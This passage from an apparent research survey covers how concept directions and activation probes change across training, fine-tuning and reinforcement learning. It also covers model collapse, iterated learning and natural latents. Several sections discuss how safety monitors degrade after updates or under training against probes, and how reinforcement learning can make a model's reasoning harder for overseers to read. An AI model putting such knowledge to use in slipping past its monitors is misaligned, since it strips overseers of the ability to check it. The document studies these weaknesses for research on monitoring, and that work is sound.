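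Ge and colleagues also measured persistence directly. Some features were present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted once formed. The typical one was present in more than 60 per cent of the 32 checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which could be present in at most 21 checkpoints, or about 66 per cent.

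The features' directions were less stable. Even for the same feature, directions from before and after step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular. After that they rotated slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from just after step 1,000. That step is about 2 billion tokens into Pythia's training, within the period when Pythia-1B learned agreement. A probe fitted before this point would probably be useless afterwards, but one fitted later has a fair chance of continuing to work.

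### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers mostly use two kinds of further training. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The usual algorithm is GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem.

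Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, compared the two on four chat models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training each on mathematics or programming. They tracked seven concepts: refusal, sycophancy, stereotypes, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), self-awareness, power-seeking and coordination with other AI systems. For each concept they collected contrasting examples, such as power-seeking and neutral choices, and averaged the activation vectors of each side to get μ₊ and μ₋. Their measure of change is

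ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

Supervised fine-tuning pushed the ratio below 1 for several concepts, notably refusal and power-seeking, but barely changed it for stereotypes and coordination. RLVR left the ratios close to 1. Behaviour also changed less after RLVR. Across 15 aspects of alignment, test results moved by an average of 1.53 percentage points after RLVR, compared with 4.96 after supervised fine-tuning.

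Some of the difference between the two methods may come from how far each moved the network, rather than from reinforcement learning inherently disturbing concepts less. The supervised runs used learning rates two to four times as high and took more than twice as many steps. The RLVR runs also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs. When Elcock and colleagues added such a penalty to supervised fine-tuning, strengthening it raised the ratio for refusal in one model from 0.87 to 0.92. Each combination of model, method and task also had only one run.

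Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version that someone else had trained further with GRPO on school mathematics. The concept was the difference between reasoning problems and factual questions, with 200 prompts of each kind, roughly matched for length. The cosine between the concept's directions before and after training averaged 0.45 across the network's 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in a middle layer. Yet a probe refitted to the later model still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00.

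The prompts make this a poor test of a concept of reasoning. A classifier given only word counts reached an AUC of 0.99, so a probe could succeed by detecting mathematical vocabulary. The low cosine is harder to dismiss, because one of Nabi's two methods for finding the direction just subtracts one average from the other, with no fitting that could vary.

### How far the results conflict

Elcock and colleagues measured the distance between two averages, and Nabi measured the angle of the line joining them. That line can rotate by 63° without changing the distance, so both results could hold for the same network. The researchers also agree that the information survived reinforcement learning.

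Other measurements of reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with Nabi's. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos examined one checkpoint from each of four model families that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts kept a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO training on mathematics. They trained one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints together and measured how each feature's average strength changed. The change was gradual and larger in late layers, and only about ten features changed much. This second result is weaker evidence about directions because the SAE keeps them fixed, so a rotation would appear as one feature weakening while others grew stronger.

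The most likely explanation is that Nabi's checkpoint had changed more. In its last layer, the activation vector for the same prompt had an average cosine of 0.49 with the original, compared with at least 0.9998 in the checkpoints Tsatsos tested. If nearly everything in a network moves, the direction of any one concept will probably move too. Nabi had no unrelated directions to compare with, but Tsatsos built 38 for models trained on another model's reasoning, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Most rotated about as much as the safety direction.

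It is unclear why that checkpoint changed so much, because Nabi did not train it and the study does not include its settings. The model is also smaller than the others. The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning usually changes directions very little, but the training method alone does not guarantee this.

### When the reading changes and the behaviour does not

In the models that Elcock and colleagues trained, changes in the distance between averages correlated with changes in behaviour. The correlation was 0.81 for refusal, and its magnitude ranged from 0.57 for coordination to 0.95 for power-seeking. Internal readings therefore seem like a good substitute for testing behaviour.

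Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning can shift a model's readings along trait directions without a matching change in its answers. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. As that share grew, the readings and misaligned answers rose together in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons in writing before it answers, the readings also rose steadily, but the answers stayed as well aligned as those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 per cent. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model's answers shifted steadily too.

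The internal change was therefore real, but the written reasoning that came before the answer compensated for it. (Training can also change the language of that reasoning, which is a separate problem.) A researcher would have missed the change by testing only the answers in the default setting, and would have wrongly predicted bad answers from the readings alone.

Du and colleagues steered the original model by adding to its activations the directions of features that reinforcement learning had strengthened. These features mostly marked formatting, such as step breaks and the edges of formulas. Steering raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 per cent for the trained model. Random directions did not raise the share as much. The original model could therefore already respond to the strengthened directions,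 and training seems to have made it use them more. The improvement was mainly in format, as accuracy rose much less when the graders ignored formatting.

### Old probes on new models

Companies use probes to detect harmful requests or private data while a model is running. A probe fitted before an update can fail afterwards even though the concept survives. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Duan fitted probes for four concepts at six layers, then applied them unchanged after up to twelve kinds of update, making 2,520 comparisons in all.

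After quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, AUC fell by 0.05 or more in only about 2 per cent of comparisons. After fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, it fell that far in 43 per cent, and in 54 per cent when the model was also quantized. The drop in AUC also depended on the concept.

| Concept | Comparisons in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
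|---|---|
| Private data in the text | 57% |
| Harmful request | 36% |
| High-stakes situation | 21% |
| Request that a model should refuse | 8% |

Tsatsos reports a much more reassuring result. For each of four base models, Tsatsos fitted a probe for unsafe requests and applied it unchanged to two of the model's successors, an ordinary chat model and a reasoning model trained on answers from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The safety direction rotated by 17° to 35°, but the change in AUC was only −0.011 to +0.027. On the reasoning models, the old probe kept 88 to 98 per cent of the separation that a new probe achieved, more than the 82 to 86 per cent that the cosine formula predicts. Part of the rotation may have been perpendicular to the probe, where it makes no difference.

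The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both used XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words. Duan used it for the last concept in the table, which was also the most stable. The concept of private data may be more fragile because it depends on small details of the text, as Duan suggests, and because some of the fine-tuning specifically trained the models to remove such data.

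A probe with a stable AUC can still fail as a monitor, because AUC only measures whether harmful prompts rank above harmless ones, and a monitor also needs a threshold. On a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were not, Tsatsos's probes raised false alarms on 29 to 42 per cent in the base models. At the same threshold, the false alarm rate was 38 to 68 per cent in the reasoning models, though the probes' AUC had barely changed.

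### Refitting and realigning

If a probe performs worse after further training, researchers can fit a new one. Duan did this in 42 comparisons, and the new probe recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC, so most of the information had survived. But refitting requires labelled examples, and the new probe may pick up a different concept that fits the same labels.

Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same ordinary texts through the old and new models and fits a map A that turns each new activation vector into an approximation of the old one. The original probe then scores A·h instead of h. In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 failing cases by a lenient criterion, recovery of at least half the lost AUC. The probes for private data recovered almost completely, with AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861 compared with 0.855 originally. Random maps, and maps fitted to mismatched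 pairs of texts, made the results worse. The method requires a copy of the old model that can still be run.

A probe's design also affects how well it transfers to later checkpoints during pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that use a model's internals to predict how well it will do on a task. One type, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint of OLMo3. The AUC of a type based on LoRA fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

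The hardest test for a probe is training that uses the probe's own output as a target, because the network could learn to change that output without changing the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that new probes, fitted from scratch after such training, still separated harmful from harmless text almost as well as in the original model. But some later layers became harder to read when the experimenters kept retraining the probe along with the model.

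## Recursion: concepts built on or trained from the learner's own output

A process is recursive when its output becomes its next input. A learner can do this by defining new concepts in terms of those it already has, as schoolchildren do when they learn multiplication as repeated addition. It can also train on text, images or answers that it or a predecessor produced. Reinforcement learning is an example, since the model learns from its own attempts at problems. In both kinds of recursion, later steps can build on earlier mistakes.

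### Building routines out of routines

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system of that name that learns concepts as pieces of computer code. Each task consists of a few examples, such as some lists of numbers with their sorted versions, and DreamCoder has to write a program that fits them. It starts with a small set of basic operations and repeats three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the tasks, guided by a neural network that estimates which operations each task is likely to need.
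2. It looks for code that recurs in the solutions and stores the most useful pieces as new routines in a library.
3. It trains the neural network on the solved tasks and on random programs assembled from the library.

In the second step, *library learning*, DreamCoder compresses its solutions by looking for routines that minimise the combined length of the library and all the solutions rewritten with it. If ten solutions contain the same fragment of 12 operations, storing the fragment once and calling it ten times takes about 22 units instead of 120. Two solutions may share a fragment only after they are rewritten. For example, DreamCoder had one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number. It searched roughly 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting them and found that both contain *map*, which applies any given operation to each element.

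DreamCoder learned to sort lists by building each routine from earlier ones. It first learned *filter*, which keeps the elements of a list that pass a test. It used *filter* in a routine that finds the largest element, then used that routine in another that finds the nth largest. The sorting program uses this last routine to take the largest element, then the second largest, and so on. It makes five calls to the library and took less than ten minutes to find. Written in basic operations, the same program has 32 calls, and a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

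The library also made a large difference in text editing, where DreamCoder solved 3.7 per cent of problems before learning and 79.6 per cent afterwards, with ten minutes per problem. In another experiment, it started with arithmetic and operations on lists and learned 93 per cent of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It first built vector sums and inner products, then a general inverse-square law that covers both gravity and electric force. Building these concepts is a small-scale case of a learner replacing the terms of its world model.

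A routine of this kind has an exact definition, and the program clearly uses it, because it calls the routine by number. Both facts are hard to establish for a feature of a sparse autoencoder. But an exact definition can still be hard to understand. The routines have no names, and reading one means looking up every routine it calls, then every routine those call. If each routine calls three others, a routine four levels above the basic operations expands into 3⁴ = 81 of them. Compression also favours code that recurs, whether or not a person would find it worth naming.

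### Giving the routines names

In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) had a language model name the routines. Their system, also called LILO, finds recurring code with a faster compression program and shows the language model examples of each routine in use. Routine 42 in the text-editing library matched any of the letters a, e, i, o and u, and the language model named it "vowel_regex" (a regex is a pattern for matching text). A later routine for replacing consonants is fairly easy to read because it represents a consonant as "not vowel_regex".

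Names also affect the system itself, because a language model writes most of its programs. The table gives the average share of test tasks solved over three runs.

| What the system uses | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model, numbered routines | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model, named routines | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
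| Named routines and systematic search | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

Numbered routines made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. Naming the routines recovered part of the loss in two of them, but the model still did slightly or considerably worse than with no library. The full system did best, though much of its advantage came from the search. A language model with search and no library solved 76.6, 96.4 and 37.8 per cent of the tasks. The library produced a sizeable gain only in drawing, where the full system's results had a standard deviation of 22 points. The routines themselves do seem to be good. When Grand and colleagues froze the libraries and searched without a language model, the search solved 64.3 per cent of the text-editing tasks with LILO's library and 41.6 per cent with DreamCoder's.

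LILO also rebuilds its library from the basic operations in every round. Many routines come back each time, and poor early choices can drop out. Rebuilding does not remove a weakness in the naming, which is that the language model names routines in sequence and sees its earlier descriptions. In the drawing library, it correctly described one polygon routine as increasing an angle at each step, then described another the same way, though it was unclear which angle the description meant. It described a third as doubling a length that stays constant.

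### Chains of learners

Those naming errors occur because a model treats its own output as evidence. *Iterated learning*, a framework cognitive scientists developed to study how languages change, describes this situation in general terms. The first learner sees some data, adopts a hypothesis about what produced them, and produces new data from that hypothesis. The next learner sees only the new data and repeats the process.

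Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain leads if every learner follows Bayes' rule. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability P(h) for each hypothesis h. After seeing data d, it computes the posterior probability

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Suppose each learner then *samples*, adopting each hypothesis with its posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h converges over successive learners to the prior P(h), whatever the first learner believed.

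For example, suppose a new word could mean "any pet" or "dogs only". Every learner starts with a probability of 0.8 for the broad meaning and 0.2 for the narrow one, then observes whether the previous learner uses the word for a certain rabbit. A learner with the broad meaning does so with probability 0.9. A learner with the narrow meaning does so with probability 0.3, because people use words loosely. After hearing the word used for the rabbit, the next learner gives the broad meaning a probability of

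0.8 × 0.9 / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.923.

If the speaker doesn't use it, the figure is 0.08 / 0.22 ≈ 0.364. The chance that the next learner adopts the broad meaning therefore depends on what the current one believes:

- after a learner with the broad meaning, 0.9 × 0.923 + 0.1 × 0.364 ≈ 0.87
- after a learner with the narrow meaning, 0.3 × 0.923 + 0.7 × 0.364 ≈ 0.53

If 80 per cent of learners in one generation have the broad meaning, the share in the next is 0.8 × 0.867 + 0.2 × 0.532 = 0.80, so the share stays the same. A chain that starts with the narrow meaning approaches this level quickly. The probability of the broad meaning is 0.53 for the second learner, then 0.71, 0.77 and 0.79 for the next three.

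The general proof has the same form. If the hypotheses in one generation follow the prior, the data they produce have exactly the probabilities P(d) that the next learners expect. Sampling then gives hypothesis h with probability

Σ_d P(h | d) P(d) = Σ_d P(d | h) P(h) = P(h).

Intuitively, the chain settles at the prior because the first learner's data enter it once, while the prior enters in every generation. The amount of data affects only how fast it settles. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, each generation would close 6 per cent of the remaining gap rather than two thirds, but the chain would still settle at 0.8.

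The distribution over meanings becomes stable, but even then about one learner in five adopts a different meaning from the previous learner in its chain.

The theorem requires that all learners have the same prior, that they know how the data arise, and that the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other. It also requires that learners sample their hypotheses from the posterior. Learners who instead pick the most probable hypothesis would adopt the broad meaning after a "yes" and the narrow one after a "no", as long as the prior probability of the broad meaning is between 0.25 and 0.875. The probability of the broad meaning would then settle at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 for any prior in that range. With a prior above 0.875, every learner after the first would adopt the broad meaning. For such learners, the prior still influences the result, but its value can no longer be determined from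 the end of the chain.

This makes the theorem harder to apply to neural networks, since Griffiths and Kalish note that ordinary training can be interpreted as picking the most probable hypothesis. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies the idea to prompts instead of training. The method feeds a model's answers back to it as new evidence and uses the end of the chain to estimate the model's prior. That estimate is reliable only if the model samples its answers. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a model's choices are random or deterministic.

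### Model collapse

A learner that only copies the frequencies in its data has no prior that could restore what is missing from them. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes *model collapse*, the result of training generative models on the output of earlier ones. A model first loses information about rare cases. Later, its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

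Sampling alone can eliminate a concept. Suppose a concept occurs in one text in 1,000, and each generation of a model trains on 1,000 texts from the one before. The chance that none of the first 1,000 contains the concept is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If none does, a model that copies frequencies gives the concept a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it. If the chain runs long enough, only one kind of text remains. Shumailov and colleagues also proved that a normal distribution repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples eventually loses all its variance, even though each estimate of the variance is unbiased. With 100 samples per generation, the typical variance halves about every 70 generations.

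They then fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on a collection of Wikipedia text and trained each later model on its predecessor's continuations of that text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. The first model scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later training included none of the original text. It rose only slightly when they kept a random 10 per cent of that text, although those models also trained for twice as many passes. The models produced their text by searching for very probable continuations instead of sampling, which probably made rare wording disappear faster.

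Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that new data rarely replace old data in practice. They compared replacing each dataset with accumulating all of them, including the original. For a chain of linear regressions in which the first model has error c, the error of the nth is

- c × n if each new dataset replaces the last
- c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if the datasets accumulate.

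The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error is 10c under the first sum and 1.55c under the second. Accumulation limits the error because the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the training set when they are added, and squaring the error shrinks their effect to 1/i². Keeping the real data also matters, because if a purely synthetic dataset grows at the same rate, the error still rises without limit, though only logarithmically.

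Small language models trained on children's stories behaved as this predicts. Their test loss rose when data were replaced and stayed level or fell when data accumulated. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment started one generation into a chain.) For pictures of faces, the error of a chain of variational autoencoders rose slowly even when data accumulated. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories. A chain can apparently lose rarer concepts while keeping common ones and a tolerable average error.

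Whether accumulation prevents collapse also depends on how collapse is defined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit as collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as an error well above that from the same amount of natural data. In the regression example, ten times as much natural data would reduce the error to about c/10, so an error of 1.55c after ten generations would count as collapse by this definition. The difference in definitions probably explains some of the conflicting results in the literature, such as the proof cited in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

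### Language drift under reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program usually checks only the final answer, so the reward does not depend on how the model words its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied how far that wording can move from human language. (This is a change in what the model writes, separate from the rotation of directions inside it.) They define drift as the average, over prompts, of

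KL(human ‖ model),

where both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. Drift is high if the model gives very low probability to things that people write fairly often.

Sullivan and Koller prove that in supervised training, drift has a finite upper limit if every checkpoint fits a fixed dataset at least as well as the previous one. They also prove that in reinforcement learning, drift can be arbitrarily large even if reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next, and that for any cap on drift, some looser cap would allow a higher reward. They conclude that to get better performance, developers may have to accept reasoning that is harder to monitor.

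The first two results concern what is possible. A "training run" in the proof is any series of checkpoints whose reward never falls, and the proof constructs one that moves toward the least humanlike reasoning available. Actual training may never take that path, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, citing evidence that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting model. The supervised limit may also be enormous, because it grows with the largest ratio of a text's probability among people to its probability in the dataset.

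The limit exists because the dataset is fixed, so the contrast is not between supervised and reinforcement learning. A chain in which each model imitates the last, as in model collapse, is also supervised, but the theorem does not cover it.

The third result does not establish a conflict between accuracy and readable reasoning, because the definition counts accuracy as drift. Suppose a model reasons in exactly the same words as people, and people give a certain wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If the model gives that answer 1 per cent of the time, its drift is 0.14. If it gives it once in a million times, its drift is 1.06, and if it never gives it, its drift is infinite, even though its reasoning is still perfectly readable. Sullivan and Koller reply that if the same reasoning leads people to a wrong answer and the model to the right one, its meaning must have changed. That is plausible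 for problems that people consistently get wrong, but much less so for ordinary slips.

Their experiments measure readability more directly. They trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, with five seeds for each method. They then cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points and had other language models guess the answer it was leading to, without seeing the problem. In the last two columns of the table, a negative number means the reasoning was less legible after reinforcement learning (RL) than after supervised training. One test used three small chat models as readers, two of them from the same families as the Llama and Qwen models being tested. The other used copies of the tested model, trained the same way but with different seeds.

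| Model | Correct before training | Correct after RL | Correct after supervised training | Legibility to chat models | Legibility between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The pattern was similar when Sullivan and Koller compared checkpoints with about equal accuracy. They suggest that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve them. The hypothesis is reasonable, but three models from different families, tested on one set of problems, provide only weak support for it.

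The lower legibility between seeds also has a simpler explanation. The supervised runs all imitated the same written solutions, which would make them resemble one another, while the reinforcement-learning runs had no common text to imitate. The scores compare the two methods with each other, not with the model before training, so some of the gap may come from supervised training making the reasoning clearer. Either way, models trained with the same reward but no shared text can end up less able to read each other's reasoning, so a second copy of a model may not be a dependable monitor for the first.

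### Outside data, shared priors and penalties

Fixed data from outside the loop are the best-supported way to stabilise a recursive process. In the word example, suppose every learner also sees the same two outside observations, in each of which a competent speaker declined to use the word for the rabbit. These observations lower the probability of the broad meaning from 0.8 to 0.008 / 0.106, or about 0.08. The theorem still applies with 0.08 as the new prior, so the chain settles there. This result remains consistent with the outside evidence, but running the chain longer adds no information beyond those two observations.

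DreamCoder's tasks serve the same purpose. About half of its neural network's training examples are programs it made up, but the rest come from real tasks, and running a program shows whether it works. Few concepts in ordinary text can be checked this way. For generative models, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the share of real data has to stay high enough, so someone must collect real data and distinguish it from synthetic data. Accumulating all the data also makes the training set larger in each generation. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), the excess synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

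A shared prior needs no outside data and works from any starting point, but the chain ends up reflecting the learners' biases, whatever the world is like. That would be useful if the biases favoured concepts people can understand. However, a neural network's prior is a by-product of its architecture and training, and nobody knows how to specify a prior that favours human concepts in general.

A penalty on change keeps a learner close to its starting point, including any errors there. Reports conflict on whether such penalties reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller cite the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Penalizing this made the reasoning more readable but the answers less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model whose language consistency fell to zero when only accuracy was rewarded. Adding a reward for consistency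 fixed this without reducing accuracy. Keeping to one language is a modest demand, so its effect on accuracy may depend mostly on the model and the task. Keeping every step understandable could reduce accuracy more.

*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) builds the constraint into the task instead. A frozen weaker model can take over the reasoning at any word boundary, so the stronger model gets more reward when the weaker model can continue from what it has written. The stronger model's word choice stayed closer to the weaker model's than it did under ordinary reinforcement learning. The method requires running a second model throughout training, and a person may not be able to follow reasoning that a weaker model can continue.

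## Translatability: whether one learner's concept can be expressed in another's

A person can follow a model's reasoning only if the model's concepts can be expressed in the person's own terms. Even if the model and the person make the same predictions, such a translation may not exist. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularised the problem that two theories can agree about everything anyone could observe and still explain it by different unobserved things.

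Suppose a clinic records whether each patient has a fever and whether the patient has a cough. Half the patients have a fever, half have a cough, and 90 per cent have both or neither. At least three explanations fit these records:

- Alice posits an illness that matches fever exactly and coughing in 90 per cent of patients.
- Bob posits an illness that matches coughing exactly and fever in 90 per cent of patients.
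- A third learner posits an infection that each symptom matches, independently of the other, in 94.7 per cent of patients.

All three predict the same share of patients with each combination of symptoms. But Alice and Bob disagree about one patient in ten, so knowing that Bob considers someone ill is not enough to determine whether Alice does.

Alice's latent variable Λ_A *translates* into Bob's, Λ_B, if it is a function of Bob's. In terms of entropy, this means that

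H(Λ_A | Λ_B) = 0,

so that no uncertainty about Alice's variable remains once Bob's is known. In the clinic 0.47 bits remain, out of 1. Translation can also work in one direction only. "Hot or cold" is a function of the exact temperature, but the exact temperature is not a function of "hot or cold".

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when Alice can be sure that her latent translates into Bob's without knowing what Bob's is. They assume that the two learners agree on how to divide what they observe into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about both. They also assume *mediation*, which means that each learner's latent accounts for all the dependence between the parts:

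P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The illnesses that Alice and Bob posit both satisfy this. What they lack is *redundancy*, which requires that either part alone reveal the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled down in a closed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two separate regions. Temperature satisfies redundancy because either region alone gives a precise estimate of it. A trillion molecules of air, which fit in a cube about three hundredths of a millimetre wide, determine it to within about one part in a million. It satisfies mediation because collisions scramble everything else, so once the temperature is known, the details of one region give almost no information about the details of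 the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates determines any latent that is redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's is redundant. Once we know Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we compute from X₁ is independent of anything we compute from X₂. But we can compute Alice's latent from either one, so it is independent of itself. If it takes some value with probability p, then p = p × p, so p is 0 or 1, which means that Bob's latent determines Alice's.

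Redundancy is also necessary for a guarantee. Bob might use X₁ as his latent, which trivially satisfies mediation because once X₁ is known, nothing about it is left to depend on X₂. He might also use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it has to be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is redundancy. This half of the proof relies on Bob being allowed to just memorise a variable. If his latent has to be compact, Alice may well be able to translate concepts that fail the redundancy condition, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

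The results also hold approximately. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then H(Λ_A | Λ_B) is at most ε_med + 2ε_red. In the paper's example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before the first flip, every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The coin's bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority result is nearly redundant, since the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins within about 0.03 of fair, for which either side could come up more often.

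The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. The actual figure is about 0.04 bits. The majority leaves much more uncertainty about the bias, because a majority of heads is compatible with any bias from just under a half up to 1. The majority is in effect the bias rounded to two values. Finer rounding would explain more of the dependence between the batches, but the rounded values estimated from different batches would differ more often.

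Similar trade-offs arise for any continuous quantity, and they expose a gap in the theory. An earlier version of the theory allowed latents that stay uncertain even when all the observables are known, but its guarantee was weaker. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate latent of this kind exists, there is also an approximate latent of the stricter kind, which the observables determine. The forum version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

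### Equal predictions and an agreed division

Learners rarely make exactly the same predictions, but the argument still holds approximately when their predictions are close. If f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) almost always agree according to Alice, they also almost always agree according to anyone whose predictions are close to hers. The linear theorem for language models is less robust to small differences, because models that assign nearly the same probabilities can still have very different representations.

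The theorem applies only to observables on which Alice and Bob agree, though they may disagree about other things. A system that predicts much better than people makes different predictions from theirs, and the concepts people would most like translated may be the ones that give the system its advantage.

The agreed division matters more than it seems to, because learners who divide the same data differently can find different natural latents. Suppose two newspapers each print yesterday's weather and yesterday's football score. If Alice divides the material by newspaper, each part contains the weather and the score, so the pair (weather, score) is a natural latent. If Bob divides it by subject, one part holds both weather reports and the other holds both scores. These parts are independent, so they share no information and Bob's natural latent is a constant. Yet Alice and Bob have read the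 same pages and predict them equally well. Spatial divisions have a similar problem, since adjacent regions of a gas share more than their temperature.

Bob's latent also has to explain *all* the dependence between the two parts. If Bob has a thousand concepts that do this jointly, the theorem guarantees that together they determine Alice's latent, but not that any one of them matches it. The theorem also doesn't limit how complicated the function from Bob's latent to Alice's may be. When Bob's latent is a complete record of the molecules in one region, translating temperature means doing the whole calculation of temperature from that record. Sutter and colleagues showed that the existence of an unrestricted map can mean little, and although this map is less arbitrary, someone still has to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that learners who want to communicate would still have to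 work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### When no natural latent exists

No natural latent exists in the clinic. A redundant latent would have to satisfy f₁(fever) = f₂(cough), because some patients have both symptoms, and f₁(fever) = f₂(no cough), because some have a fever but no cough. Applying the same reasoning to the other two combinations shows that all the values must be equal, so the latent is a constant and cannot explain why fever and coughing go together.

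Allowing approximation does not help much. Alice's illness mediates perfectly between the symptoms, but a patient's cough leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the illness. The third learner's infection is somewhat better, since either symptom leaves only 0.30 bits. In general, an exact natural latent exists only if the two parts always obey some exact constraint and are otherwise independent.

With more symptoms, the infection would be very nearly a natural latent. Suppose the clinic records ten, each of which matches the infection in 94.7 per cent of patients, and divides them into two groups of five. The majority of symptoms in either group then gives the wrong answer in only 0.14 per cent of patients. Alice's illness is no longer a candidate, because fever alone does not explain why the other nine symptoms occur together. Natural latents are thus most likely where many parts of the world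 carry the same information. Grouping the observables also helps. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell get much better error bounds by comparing the first 500 rolls with the last 500 than by treating all 1,000 as separate observables.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but people's concepts come in layers. Knowing that an animal is a dog explains some of what we see, and knowing that it is a labrador explains more. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* deals with many latents at once and records which observables each one is about. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, compares it to an information desk whose clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, a clerk fetches every notebook that has any of those tags. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text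 as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

In a small example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three words are then each chosen from two options for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic is one bit, and each word choice adds another. The table shows how many bits one has to read to answer different questions.

| How the information is filed | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
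|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each whole word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic filed under all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Least possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

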